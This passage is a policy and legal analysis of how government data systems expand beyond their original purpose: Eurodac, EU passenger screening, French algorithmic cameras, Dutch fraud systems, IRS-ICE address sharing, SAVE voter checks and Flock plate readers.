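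In 1990 European governments signed the Dublin Convention, which set rules for which country must examine an asylum claim. To apply such rules, officials in Germany may need to know whether an applicant has already applied in Austria, or whether Greek border guards caught them crossing irregularly. They send the applicant's fingerprints to the Eurodac database, which compares them with prints from other countries and returns any match. This matching doesn't require machine learning.

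The European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (2000) limited Eurodac to this task. Police had no access, and member states were supposed to penalize anyone who used the data for another purpose. *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013) gave access to national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) made Eurodac a general migration database and added face recognition. The 2024 regulation began to apply on June 12, 2026, together with the wider asylum reforms described in Euronews' *EU Migration Pact* (2026).

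| | 2000 law | 2013 law | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use from | January 2003 | July 2015 | June 2026 |
| Purposes | Deciding which country handles an asylum claim | The same, plus fighting terrorism and serious crime | Ten, including immigration control, child protection, policing, visa and travel checks, and statistics |
| People stored | Asylum applicants and irregular border crossers | The same groups | Also people staying illegally, people rescued at sea, resettled refugees and, from 2029, people under temporary protection |
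| Personal data | Fingerprints and sex, but no names | The same | Also face, name, nationality, date and place of birth, a copy of an identity document, and any security warning |
| Minimum age | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Retention | 10 years for applicants, 2 years for border crossers | 10 years and 18 months | 10 years for applicants, 5 years for most others |
| Police access | None | By fingerprint, if other databases had failed to identify the person | By fingerprint, face or name, even if another database has produced a match |

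Lawmakers also reduced the privacy protection of recognized refugees. Under the 2000 law, Eurodac blocked a person's record once a country had recognized them as a refugee. The 2013 law let police search such records for three years after the person received protection, and the 2024 law lets them search until the record expires. Lawmakers did shorten the storage of border crossers' fingerprints in 2013, but they lengthened it in 2024.

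### From a change of purpose to a development

The official argument for police access in 2013 was that investigators of terrorism and serious crime need the fullest possible information, and that a fingerprint at the scene is sometimes their only evidence. Lawmakers admitted that giving police access was "a change of the original purpose of Eurodac" and interfered with people's right to private life. They tried to justify the interference by attaching conditions.

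An investigator first had to search the national fingerprint database, those of other member states and, where the rules allowed, the EU's visa database. If none of them identified the person, the investigator could send a verifying authority a request explaining why a search was needed. This authority checked that the crime was serious, that the request concerned a specific case, and that a search was likely to help substantially. It could belong to the same organization as the investigator but had to act independently. In an emergency, it could run the search first and check the conditions afterward.

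These conditions rule out speculative searches of the database, but they don't address the Article 29 Working Party's objection that police access would stigmatize asylum seekers. If a refugee and a citizen, neither with a criminal record, both leave fingerprints at the scene of a robbery, police can identify the refugee through Eurodac but may have no prints with which to identify the citizen. Lawmakers acknowledged the problem in the 2013 law, which called for monitoring of whether police access led to indirect discrimination.

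The 2024 law keeps the verifying authority but loosens the conditions for a search. Police may now search by name or face when they have no fingerprints. They still have to check other databases first, but a match there no longer prevents them from searching Eurodac, because a suspect may use several identities. They can skip these checks if a shared EU identity register shows that Eurodac holds a record of the person.

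Lawmakers also went from calling police access a change of purpose in the 2013 law to calling it "a further development to the original purpose of Eurodac" in the 2024 law. This is very close to what Koops meant by a transformation that looks linear. In the 2024 law they also repeated the European Commission's view from 2005 that the threshold for searching Eurodac must always be "significantly higher" than for criminal databases, but a few paragraphs later they promised police "broader and simpler access".

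### The reasons given in 2024

Most of the 2024 changes concern immigration control. Governments had trouble identifying people they wanted to deport, and Jacob (2025) explains in *Managing migration through data* that many countries of origin want copies of identity documents before they take someone back. The old Eurodac held no such copies, and no EU database recorded people staying illegally. Eurodac's new five-year storage period matches the possible length of an entry ban after deportation. Governments may now also share some Eurodac data with non-EU countries to arrange a deportation, as long as they do not reveal that the person applied for asylum.

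Peers, a law professor at Royal Holloway, University of London, compared the new rules with the old ones shortly before the final vote. He complained mainly that the Commission had produced no impact assessment specifically for the Eurodac changes, so its reasons did not rest on detailed statistics. He saw no case for using Eurodac for deportations when governments had just expanded another database, the Schengen Information System, to do the same thing. The EU planned to keep resettled refugees' data for five years because they would probably have long-term residence by then, and he asked why it would keep other refugees' data for ten. A proposal made during the negotiations would have deleted people's data once they obtained long-term residence, but it was dropped.

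Lawmakers justified the lower minimum age as a way to protect children, because fingerprints and photographs could help to find missing children or reunite them with relatives. This is a serious reason, but it supports only a narrower rule, under which young children's data would be stored solely for finding children and their families. The rule they adopted puts extra limits on police use of data against children under 14 but leaves the data available for immigration control. Jacob doubts whether the data will work well even for identification, because children's faces and fingerprints change as they grow. Officials may not use force to obtain the data but may, as a last resort, use "a proportionate degree of coercion". Peers found this distinction uncomfortable to read.

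Eurodac still does its original job. In 2025 it revealed more than 210,000 cases in which an asylum seeker was already registered in another EU country, according to Euractiv's *Eurodac-Daten stellen die EU-Migrationsvorschriften auf die Probe*. This is evidence that the database can find repeat registrations, but it doesn't show whether the new uses were necessary. It is also too early to judge the new uses by their results. Biometric Update's *Eurodac rollout exposes uneven readiness across EU* reports that 11 days before the 2026 launch, only 11 of the 27 member states had declared that they were fully set up. The database then held 7.1 million sets of fingerprints, about 6.8 million of them from applications for protection.

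### Passenger records and the Court of Justice

The EU also screens airline passengers, who include many more voters than the people recorded in Eurodac. A 2016 directive requires airlines to send governments passenger name records, the information that people give when they book and check in. The directive covers 19 categories of data, including names, payment details and identity documents.

*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) describes how the screening works. A national passenger information unit compares the records with databases, such as lists of wanted people. It can also test them against preset criteria, which might treat cash payment, a last-minute booking or an unusually long route as suspicious. A member of staff must review every automatic match before the unit passes it to the police,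 customs or border guards, who may then stop the passenger. The screening can use fixed rules, without machine learning.

The directive applies to all flights between the EU and other countries, and it lets governments add flights within the EU. Belgium also extended the screening to other forms of transport, including sea travel. The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged the system, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case in 2022. The court had annulled the law on telephone records in 2014, but it left this directive in force and interpreted it so narrowly that governments could no longer use some of the powers it seemed to give them.

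A government may now screen every flight within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise, it must limit screening to particular routes, travel patterns or airports and have reasons for choosing them. The court also barred self-learning systems that could change the screening criteria without human intervention. Staff may not pass on a match unless they have a reasonable suspicion, and a passenger who learns they were singled out must receive enough explanation to decide whether to go to court.

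These limits give passengers protection that the original vote did not. But governments keep the criteria secret, and most passengers never learn that a computer flagged them, so few can use their right to an explanation. Wernick and colleagues also criticize the court for relying on human reviewers without considering how many innocent people the system will flag for review. They cite an estimate of 500,000 false positives a year in the EU, which assumes that the screening is 99.9 percent accurate. Nobody outside the authorities can check that assumption, because the directive doesn't require governments to report their error rates.

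### How many false alarms would the public accept?

Since the real error rate is secret, Wernick and colleagues studied the rate that people would tolerate. In April 2023 they surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland, chosen to represent the country's population. To test how people would react if the screening spread, they randomly assigned 772 of them to questions about air travel and 778 to the same questions about ferries.

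Each respondent read about a group of 200 passengers, some of whom a computer had flagged. Police then checked the flagged passengers and found zero to four real threats and one to 30 false alarms, numbers the researchers varied at random. Respondents had to choose between finding criminals, even if that meant more false alarms, and protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even if police received fewer alerts.

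Each choice gives a range for the number of false alarms a person would accept. The researchers assumed that someone who saw ten false alarms and chose security would accept more than ten, and that someone who chose privacy would accept fewer than ten. They then combined the answers using interval regression, a method for estimating a value from ranges.

On average, respondents would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers (12.9 percent) and about 22 per 200 ferry passengers (11.1 percent). The difference was small but statistically significant, and may reflect some resistance to extending the screening. Women accepted about 29 percent more false alarms than men.

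A rate of 12.9 percent is more than a hundred times the 0.1 percent behind the estimate of 500,000 false positives. At 12.9 percent, European authorities would have to check about 140,000 people by hand every day. Respondents seem unlikely to have had such numbers in mind. The estimate for air travel is also close to 30, the highest number respondents saw, so it depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions about how people would have answered beyond that point. The choice was also partly about values, since someone who cares more about catching criminals might choose security whether the example contains five false alarms or 25.

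A more troubling result for anyone relying on public approval is that the number of real threats in the example had no detectable effect on the answers. People seem to have accepted false alarms about as readily when the police caught nobody as when they caught four criminals. If the benefit makes no difference, the answers look more like general trust in the police than a judgment that this system is worth the false alarms.

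Trust in the authorities is unusually high in Finland, and only 2.1 percent of respondents said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination there. Wernick and colleagues suggest that people may think false alarms happen to others. A majority could vote for such a system for the same reason.

### France's Olympic cameras

The French parliament was more cautious when it approved a new use of public cameras. In May 2023 it passed a law for the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games that allowed algorithmic video surveillance, in which software analyzes footage and alerts an operator to certain events. A government decree listed eight kinds of event, including an abandoned object, a fire, a person on the ground and a dangerously dense crowd.

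Lawmakers prohibited face recognition and any other biometric identification, and barred operators from linking the footage to other personal data files. The software could alert an operator, but an alert alone could not justify a decision against anyone. Authorities could use the software only at sports, cultural and recreational events that faced a particular risk, and on the transport serving them. The law covered more than the Games, so police could also use the software at concerts and football matches.

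The law authorized this as an experiment until March 31, 2025, and required an evaluation. The evaluation committee reported in early 2025 that results varied widely. The software was fairly good at detecting people in closed areas but poor at recognizing abandoned objects, falls and fires. The head of the Paris police had already said in September 2024 that he favored continuing, before he could have taken the committee's report into account.

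The government first tried to prolong the experiment through a bill on transport security. Parliament accepted an amendment extending it into 2027, but on April 24, 2025, the Constitutional Council struck down the amendment because it had too little connection with the original bill. By then the experiment's legal basis had expired under its sunset clause. The council had objected to the procedure, and the government was free to try again.

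A bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics would allow the experiment until the end of 2027. The Senate approved it in June 2025, before the National Assembly had voted on it. The law for the 2024 Games does not permit use of the software after March 2025, so any later use needs authorization from the new legislation.

The sunset clause worked in that the power ended on the promised date and the government had to ask for it again. It didn't stop the government from trying. A renewal is also easier to arrange than the original experiment was, because the cameras are still in place and the police already know how to use the software. Still, supporters have had to defend the system in public more than once, and their opponents could cite a critical evaluation. If the law had contained no end date, those opponents would have needed a majority to stop the system.

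### Face recognition without a specific vote

Mobile Fortify, the face recognition app used by US immigration agents, did not need a vote in Congress. Congress has passed several laws requiring a biometric system to record foreigners' arrivals and departures. Those laws help explain why the government photographs travelers at borders, but they did not specifically approve searching those photographs to identify people inside the country.

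For street checks, agents have a general statutory power to question anyone they believe to be a foreigner about their right to be in the United States. Congress wrote that power for conversations and documents, and an officer who asks for a name doesn't usually search a database for the person's face. The government can argue that the app is just a faster way to answer the same question. But even if a court found the app lawful, lawmakers would still not have debated who should be in the database, how reliable a match must be or what happens to a citizen the app wrongly identifies.

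Agents were already using the Mobile Fortify app when the public learned about it in June 2025 from leaked emails obtained by 404 Media. The government has since planned to offer such an app to other agencies. No sunset clause requires the government to justify the app again, so opponents have to persuade a court or a new majority in Congress to restrict it.

British plans of November 2026 would bring live facial recognition into immigration enforcement. Police in England and Wales began using this technology without an act of Parliament specifically authorizing it. They relied on their general common-law powers to prevent and detect crime, subject to data protection, equality and human rights law.

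In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The ruling allowed police to continue using the technology with clearer policies. In December 2025 the UK government began a public consultation on a dedicated legal framework.

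Immigration officers get their powers mainly from immigration statutes, so the legal basis that police have used may not cover them. Changing the target group could also lead to more false matches, because the watchlist could be far longer. A list of people wanted for violent crimes might contain a few hundred names in one city, far fewer than a list of everyone who had overstayed a visa might contain. The new use is still only planned, so Parliament can decide on it before it becomes routine.

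### People without a vote

Even the 2024 Eurodac law has clear advantages over Mobile Fortify. Peers could compare it with the previous law clause by clause and criticize the Commission's reasons before the final vote. An asylum seeker's lawyer can find out how long the data will remain in the system and what the police must do before searching it. Lawmakers also accepted responsibility for the new uses, which nobody did when officials adopted Mobile Fortify. This openness makes it hard to call Eurodac's main extensions function creep under Koops's definition, although the softer wording of 2024 shows that a change can be played down even in a published law.

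A vote by lawmakers does much less to legitimize new uses of Eurodac, because the asylum seekers whose fingerprints it holds cannot vote out a government that goes too far. Some of them are six-year-olds, who would be too young to vote even if they were citizens. Those who become citizens of a member state can vote in its national elections, but the law then requires the deletion of their Eurodac records, so by design the database contains almost nobody who could vote against its expansion.

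Eurodac's limits loosened as its lawmaking became more democratic. The first of its three laws, adopted in 2000, had the strictest limits, although the European Parliament had only given an opinion on it. According to Statewatch's *eurodac fingerprints database*, the governments in the Council adopted that law by written procedure. Parliament shared the power to make the two later laws, which widened access. This is evidence against assuming that a greater role for Parliament will produce tighter rules. But three laws are too few to show that elected politicians are worse at protecting foreigners, particularly since concern about terrorism and migration grew over the same period.

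Defenders can fairly reply that every legislature makes laws for people who cannot vote, including children and visitors, and that citizens are entitled to decide who may settle in their country. This supports Parliament's right to pass a Eurodac law, but it doesn't establish that a particular use of the database is necessary or fair. The fact that the people affected cannot vote is a reason to demand better evidence from those who propose such a use.

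Courts can provide some of the missing protection because people who cannot vote can still bring a case, but a court can rule only if someone does. Peers noted in 2024 that the Court of Justice had never ruled on the Eurodac regulation, whereas a human rights group had already persuaded it to narrow the screening of airline passengers. Someone facing deportation has little time for a case that may take years, so asylum seekers will often depend on such groups to bring one.

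Lawmakers could also protect non-voters with a time limit, as the French parliament did for people at Olympic events. Police access to Eurodac could expire after five years unless an independent evaluation showed how many searches had identified a suspect, how many had led to an innocent person, and whether police could have solved the cases without Eurodac. The European Parliament would then have to vote on whether to renew the power, with those numbers available to it.

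## Do confidentiality laws protect tax and benefit records from new uses?

The Dutch and American governments have both used tax and benefit records in ways that the people in them had little reason to expect. Such records cover almost every adult, including most eligible voters, and many countries have laws to keep them confidential, so the people in them should be better protected than the asylum seekers in Eurodac.

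### Two Dutch fraud systems

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. From 2014, a law let municipalities, the tax authority and other agencies combine records that each had collected for its own work, such as those on jobs, property, debts and benefits. An intermediary replaced the names with codes, linked the files and tested them against a risk model, a set of indicators of possible fraud. For example, one file might show someone claiming benefits as a single adult while another listed a partner at the same address. The intermediary then restored the names of the people the model had flagged and sent their files to government analysts, who decided whom to report as worth investigating. The model in effect produced a risk score with two values, flagged or not flagged.

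The government used SyRI in particular districts, which OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* describes as poor and marginalized neighborhoods. Philip Alston, then the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, warned the court hearing the case about threats to the rights of "the poorest in society", according to a comment by the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2020).

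The plaintiffs, who included human rights and privacy groups, a council representing benefit claimants and two individuals, won in February 2020. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the legislation did not comply with Article 8 of the convention, which protects private life. The judges accepted that a government may use new technology against fraud, but this government had kept the risk model secret and had no duty to tell people it had reported them, so neither those people nor the court could check whether the model was sound. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* (2020) describes the ruling as a balancing test that the government lost.

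The secrecy also makes it hard to say whether SyRI used machine learning. The government told the court that SyRI did not, but the judges could not verify this, and the law did not rule out self-learning models.

No such law authorized the Dutch tax authority's fraud-signal list (FSV, its Dutch initials). Staff used it from 2013 to record suspicions of fraud, and it eventually listed about 270,000 people. It was an ordinary database and did not use machine learning. The list was meant to help staff decide which cases to examine, but it came to affect decisions that had little to do with the original suspicion. For example, someone who asked to pay a tax debt in installments could be refused because of an entry in FSV, even if nobody had established that they had committed fraud. People generally did not know they were on the list and could not correct mistakes.

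The tax authority shut FSV down in February 2020, after journalists wrote about it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority later found that the tax authority had no legal basis for the list and had not properly defined its purpose. It also found that entries were wrong or out of date, that staff had kept them too long and that security was poor. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority €3.7 million.

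Confidentiality rules did little to prevent either system. Parliament had authorized the sharing of records in SyRI, so agencies that contributed data were obeying the law. Much of the harm from FSV occurred inside the tax authority, where a rule against disclosure to outsiders does not help. A court stopped SyRI under the broader right to private life, and the regulator punished the use of FSV under data protection law.

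### The American tax secrecy rule

Until 1976, American presidents could largely decide which officials saw tax returns. During the Watergate scandal, the public learned that President Nixon's aides had tried to use the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, against his political opponents. In response, Congress rewrote section 6103 of the tax code, under which returns and the information in them "shall be confidential" unless Congress makes an exception by law.

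One exception, in section 6103(i)(2), lets investigators in non-tax criminal cases get some IRS records with a written request from the head of their agency. It covers "return information", which is nearly everything the IRS holds about a person's taxes, except for "taxpayer return information", the part that the taxpayer supplied. Investigators normally need a judge's order to get that part.

For the purposes of this exception, Congress excluded a taxpayer's identity, including the home address, from the information that requires a judge's order, even though the address usually comes from the taxpayer. The request must still include the person's name and address and explain why the information is relevant to the investigation. The IRS may give the information only to officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, and they may use it only for that purpose.

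An agency has to supply a person's address to get one from the IRS. An investigator may have an old address and need the latest, but an agency that knows only a person's name cannot use the IRS to look up the address.

For decades the IRS encouraged immigrants without a Social Security number to file returns using a special taxpayer number, and assured them that it would use the information only for tax purposes. *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses* (Shaw, 2026) reports that 115 members of Congress told a court that Congress had repeatedly rejected proposals to use tax data for immigration enforcement; the agencies made the change in 2025.

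### A request for 1.28 million addresses

In April 2025 the IRS and ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, signed an agreement on sharing information for criminal immigration cases. ICE then sent a file of about 1.28 million people and asked for their last known addresses. In August 2025 the IRS supplied 47,289 addresses, less than 4 percent of those requested. According to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026), a government lawyer acknowledged in court that sharing on this scale was unprecedented.

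The IRS used simple matching, which didn't require machine learning. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes how the IRS found about 90 percent of the addresses. If the first name, last name and identification number in ICE's file matched an IRS record, the IRS disclosed the address in that record without comparing it with the one ICE had supplied. ICE's address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that looked like a zip code. A federal judge later observed that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" and still received an answer.

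In February 2026 the IRS admitted that some of the requests had been deficient. Some entries listed the address as "Unknown Address", and others lacked a street name or number. The IRS estimated that this affected fewer than 5 percent of the people whose addresses it had disclosed, or at most about 2,400 people. The government called it an "inadvertent misapplication" of its policy.

That estimate covers only the entries in which ICE's address turned out to be inadequate. The judge also criticized the IRS for answering requests without first establishing that they contained a real address. On that view, the faulty procedure could affect all 42,695 people whom the IRS had matched by number, even if most of their entries were complete.

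The recipient was also a problem, because government lawyers told the judge that one ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses. They argued that an investigation can begin with a broad look at data, so such an employee might be "personally and directly" engaged in it. That is hard to accept for 47,000 people, and it would mean that the condition excludes almost nobody who has a reason to open the file.

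### Why the same court ruled both ways

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has ruled twice on challenges to this arrangement, and the decisions seem to conflict. In February 2026 it refused to block the agreement, and in September it upheld an order against the way the IRS had carried it out.

The February case, *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, concerned the text of the agreement, which promised to respect section 6103. Immigrant groups argued that Congress had never intended the exception to be used to obtain addresses in bulk. The court replied that the statute plainly allowed the IRS to disclose an address upon a valid request and did not require a judge's order. It also held that the agreement was not the kind of final decision that people can challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, because it only restated duties the agencies already had.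 The judges knew about the IRS's admission by then but said the agencies' actual data sharing was not at issue in the case.

In the September case, *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*, the court found that the IRS's procedure for sharing taxpayer data with ICE departed from the agreement and was therefore a separate decision that people could challenge. The Congressional Research Service explains that the procedure probably broke the law in at least two ways. It did not require ICE to supply the taxpayer's address, and it did not limit disclosure to people personally and directly engaged in an investigation. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) quotes the judges calling the procedure a "dramatic change in agency policy".

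The rulings are compatible. If an ICE investigator has a criminal case against one named person, knows an old address and explains why the current one matters, the IRS may provide the current address, and on the February court's reading it must. If ICE sends a list of a million names so that one employee can distribute the addresses later, the IRS may not provide them. Section 6103 therefore doesn't stop immigration officers from using tax addresses, but it makes requesting them in large numbers slow. ICE could automate much of the paperwork, but the law would still require a particular person to be working on each case.

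In a third case, in February 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts barred ICE and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), from viewing, using or passing on the address data they had already received. Shaw (2026), in *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*, reports that the judge did not think ICE was "organizationally capable" of keeping data for criminal cases apart from its civil work. The separation matters because the exception covers only criminal cases, and deportation is generally a civil matter.

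The government appealed to the First Circuit, the appeals court for much of New England. It argues that the plaintiffs have suffered no harm, since foreigners must already tell DHS where they live. A DHS agency's request to the IRS for 1.28 million addresses weakens that argument. The government also dismisses the fear of mistaken identity as speculation that officials will make errors, although the IRS has admitted making some. At a hearing on October 7, 2026, the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

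Breaking confidentiality can also reduce tax revenue. Advocacy groups cite a Yale Budget Lab study estimating that immigrants' reluctance to file could cost more than $300 billion in tax revenue between 2026 and 2035. This is a forecast of how people will react, so it is much less certain than a count of missing returns would be. But even a tenth of that loss would be a very high price for 47,289 addresses.

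### From benefit claims to voter rolls

Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), another American system, has changed more than the IRS's procedure did. Congress created it in 1986 so that agencies could check whether immigrants applying for certain public benefits were eligible. An official typically entered one applicant's immigration number, and SAVE returned that person's status from federal immigration records. The official then decided whether to pay the benefit.

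States had used SAVE to check the citizenship of people on their voter rolls since 2005, as the government points out in its *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026). But before 2025 the system was poorly suited to checking a whole electorate, because it could not search by Social Security number or accept a long list of names, and it ordinarily had no record of people born in the United States.

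In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give election officials a way to check voters' citizenship, and told the Social Security Administration to make its records available. The two agencies signed an agreement on May 15, 2025, and launched an expanded version of SAVE a week later. The new version added a data source, extended the system to native-born citizens, and allowed bulk searches.

D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes how it works:

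1. A state uploads voters' names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers.
2. DHS sends them to the Social Security Administration, which compares each item with its own records and marks it true or false.
3. Social Security returns those results to DHS, with indicators for whether the person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead. If the state supplied only part of a Social Security number, DHS receives the full number for its own records.
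4. DHS shows the state the results. If SAVE can't confirm that someone is a citizen, it may tell the state to contact them, and the state may ask for proof.

This comparison of records does not require machine learning, and its mistakes come largely from outdated data. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the Social Security Administration may never learn that their status has changed. That did not matter much when the number was used mainly to track earnings.

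Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* that Texas ran its voter list through SAVE, which flagged more than 2,700 people as potential noncitizens. One of them was Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became an American citizen as a teenager, when his parents did. He did not answer the county's letter in time and lost his registration. After renewing his passport and showing it to the county, he was able to vote in the spring of 2026.

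By September 2026 the expanded SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,300, according to government figures in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). These figures don't show how rare mistakes are, because they don't include how many of the people flagged were citizens. If half were, the error rate would be about 0.02 percent among all voters checked but 50 percent among those flagged and sent a letter, and nearly all the citizens wrongly flagged would be naturalized.

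### The SAVE ruling and its reversal

When the League of Women Voters and others sued in September 2025, the agencies had not published the notice that the Privacy Act requires before a new use of records. They published notices only after the lawsuit, and DHS did so more than five months after the launch. Tens of thousands of people submitted negative comments, but the agencies changed nothing. Although a presidential order had announced the goal, the public could comment only after states had begun using the system, which is close to what Koops means by function creep.

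On June 22, 2026, in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan set aside the expanded system, ruling that it violated the Privacy Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the Social Security Act, whose confidentiality rules date to a 1937 regulation. She also linked the case to a 1960s plan for a national data center that would have combined agencies' files, probably using Social Security numbers. Public anger at that plan helped produce the Privacy Act. In her view, the agencies had built the kind of central data bank that Congress had meant to prevent, and they knew that some of the citizenship data was unreliable.

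The government asked the D.C. Circuit to let SAVE continue during the appeal. On September 4 the court refused by two votes to one, partly because the government had raised its central arguments about the Social Security Act only after losing. On September 25 the Supreme Court granted the request, with three justices dissenting. States may use the expanded SAVE again while the appeal continues.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court accepted that the plaintiffs probably had the right to sue. One of their members was a naturalized citizen in Louisiana whose Social Security record was out of date, so she would probably have had to prove her citizenship. But the majority thought the claims would probably fail because of a 1996 immigration law, section 1373. It bars any government body or official from restricting the sending of information about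 citizenship or immigration status to the immigration authorities, "notwithstanding any other provision of Federal, State, or local law". The majority thought this probably overrides the confidentiality rules in the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson disagreed. She argued that the 1996 law restrains only officials and agencies, so it does not apply when Congress itself has forbidden a disclosure. The majority called this distinction illusory because an official who refuses to share data has to invoke some law. Jackson also objected that the majority had not considered the harm to citizens who might lose their registration.

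The majority's reading has some support in the words "any other provision", but it could set aside almost any federal privacy rule whenever the immigration authorities ask about someone's status, even though the 1996 law doesn't mention Social Security numbers or a national check of voters. The ruling is provisional, and the courts may decide differently after full argument. It also seems less of a threat to the confidentiality of addresses in tax records, because an address doesn't reveal whether someone is a citizen.

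The timing of the ruling added to the dispute. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election, and the Supreme Court ruled less than six weeks before the midterms. The majority answered that officials could still use SAVE to check individual voters during that period. Individual checks are closer to what the system did before 2025, although officials would be using the expanded version.

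### Wording, standing and speed

None of the four systems is known to have used machine learning, and they were stopped at very different speeds:

| System | In use from | Stopped | What had happened by then | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | 2014 | February 2020, by a court | Agencies had profiled residents of several districts | Government said no, but the court couldn't check |
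| FSV | 2013 | February 2020, by the tax authority | Staff had listed about 270,000 people | No |
| IRS address matching | August 2025 | November 2025, by a court | ICE had received 47,289 addresses | No |
| Expanded SAVE | May 2025 | June 2026, by a court, but revived in September | States had checked more than 60 million voter records | No |

The IRS case is the best evidence for wording confidentiality laws precisely. A judge can check whether a request contains an address and whether the recipient is working on the case. The Privacy Act's test is vaguer, and officials could argue almost indefinitely about whether immigration enforcement is "compatible" with collecting tax. But precise wording can also help the government. The immigrant groups lost in February because Congress had specified that an address did not count as protected taxpayer information.

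Another statute can override even a specific ban on disclosure. The Social Security Act expressly prohibits disclosing Social Security numbers and related records, but that ban could not keep SAVE blocked once the Supreme Court had read section 1373 as an exception. The SyRI judges had more freedom because they could test the Dutch law against a human right that ranked above it. American judges in the tax and voter cases were mostly deciding what Congress had already allowed. A later law can therefore override a confidentiality rule in an ordinary statute, and sometimes an older law can too, if a court reads it in a new way.

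Someone must also be able to sue. In SyRI, rights groups could challenge the system as a whole, which mattered because the people it flagged might never find out. FSV lasted longer than it should have partly because people can't complain about a list they don't know they are on. In the American cases, the government has repeatedly argued that the plaintiffs suffered no injury. The immigrant groups in *Centro* lost on that ground in the trial court, but the appeals court disagreed. Voters flagged by SAVE were in a better position because a letter demanding proof of citizenship is good evidence of harm.

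Plaintiffs who sue early may have too little evidence, but if they wait for more, they may be too late to prevent the harm. The plaintiffs in *Centro* sued before the IRS had disclosed the addresses, and they challenged an agreement that looked lawful on paper. Those who challenged the actual procedure won, but only after the IRS had shared the data. The SAVE plaintiffs asked for a temporary block in 2025, and Judge Sooknanan refused because they had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm. By the time she ruled in their favor, some of their members had lost their voter registrations.

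### Data that cannot be recalled

Courts can end a search or a transfer, but they have much less control over information that people have already seen. The D.C. Circuit said in September that unlawful disclosures would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy".

The Massachusetts order is the nearest substitute for getting the data back. It protects people if ICE obeys it, and evidence that ICE had used an address anyway could lead to penalties. Such evidence is hard to find because people visited by an agent will rarely know whether their address came from the IRS, a landlord or a car registration. A supervisor would need an audit log that tracked each address after it left the original file.

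SAVE leaves copies of records in more places. States can download the results for every voter in a search, and DHS may have gained full Social Security numbers that the states never gave it. Blocking the system in June didn't delete those files or automatically restore canceled registrations.

The threat of punishment may do more to discourage the next disclosure. Tax law provides for damages and criminal penalties, but an official who misreads section 6103 in good faith has a defense against a claim for damages. An official who repeated what the IRS did in the summer of 2025 would find it much harder to claim good faith, and the D.C. Circuit seems to have had something like this in mind when it told the agency that it was "on notice twice over" about that conduct.

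The court also upheld a safeguard in the *Center for Taxpayer Rights* order, which requires the IRS to notify the court before it shares more addresses with ICE. The IRS may give this notice under seal to protect an investigation. The government objects that this amounts to asking permission to do something the law requires. The delay could harm an urgent investigation, but that harm is small compared with the harm from a mistake that nobody can undo. If the IRS had needed to give such notice in August 2025, someone outside the two agencies could have asked why a single employee was about to receive more than 47,000 addresses.

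## Do audits, sharing settings and local votes confine license plate readers?

The IRS now has to notify a court before it gives ICE more addresses, but American police usually need nobody's permission to search license plate records. If their department uses Flock Safety, the leading supplier, an officer enters a plate number and a reason, and may see where the car has recently been, using cameras that belong to thousands of other organizations. The safeguards are mostly local. A police department chooses whom to share its data with and can read a log of the searches, and the city or county can end the contract.

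### Cameras, searches and logs

*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study by the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights, describes how Flock's solar-powered cameras photograph every passing car. Machine learning software turns each picture into text, which goes into the company's central database. The text describes the car as well as its plate, so an officer who has no plate number can search for a red pickup with a roof rack and a broken window. According to the Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm that has sued over plate readers, Flock calls this description a "Vehicle Fingerprint".

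Police can also put a plate on a watchlist, called a hot list, and get an alert when a camera detects it. Other features find cars that often travel near each other or list the cars that visited a particular place, so an investigation can start from an address instead of a suspect. Flock had more than 80,000 cameras in 2025, and R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) puts the number at over 120,000 a year later.

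Each customer's cameras form a network. The customer can keep its data to itself, share it with organizations it picks one by one, or open the network to police within a certain distance, in the same state or across the country. Many businesses also share data with police, including the hardware chains Home Depot and Lowe's. According to Flock, businesses can't search police data.

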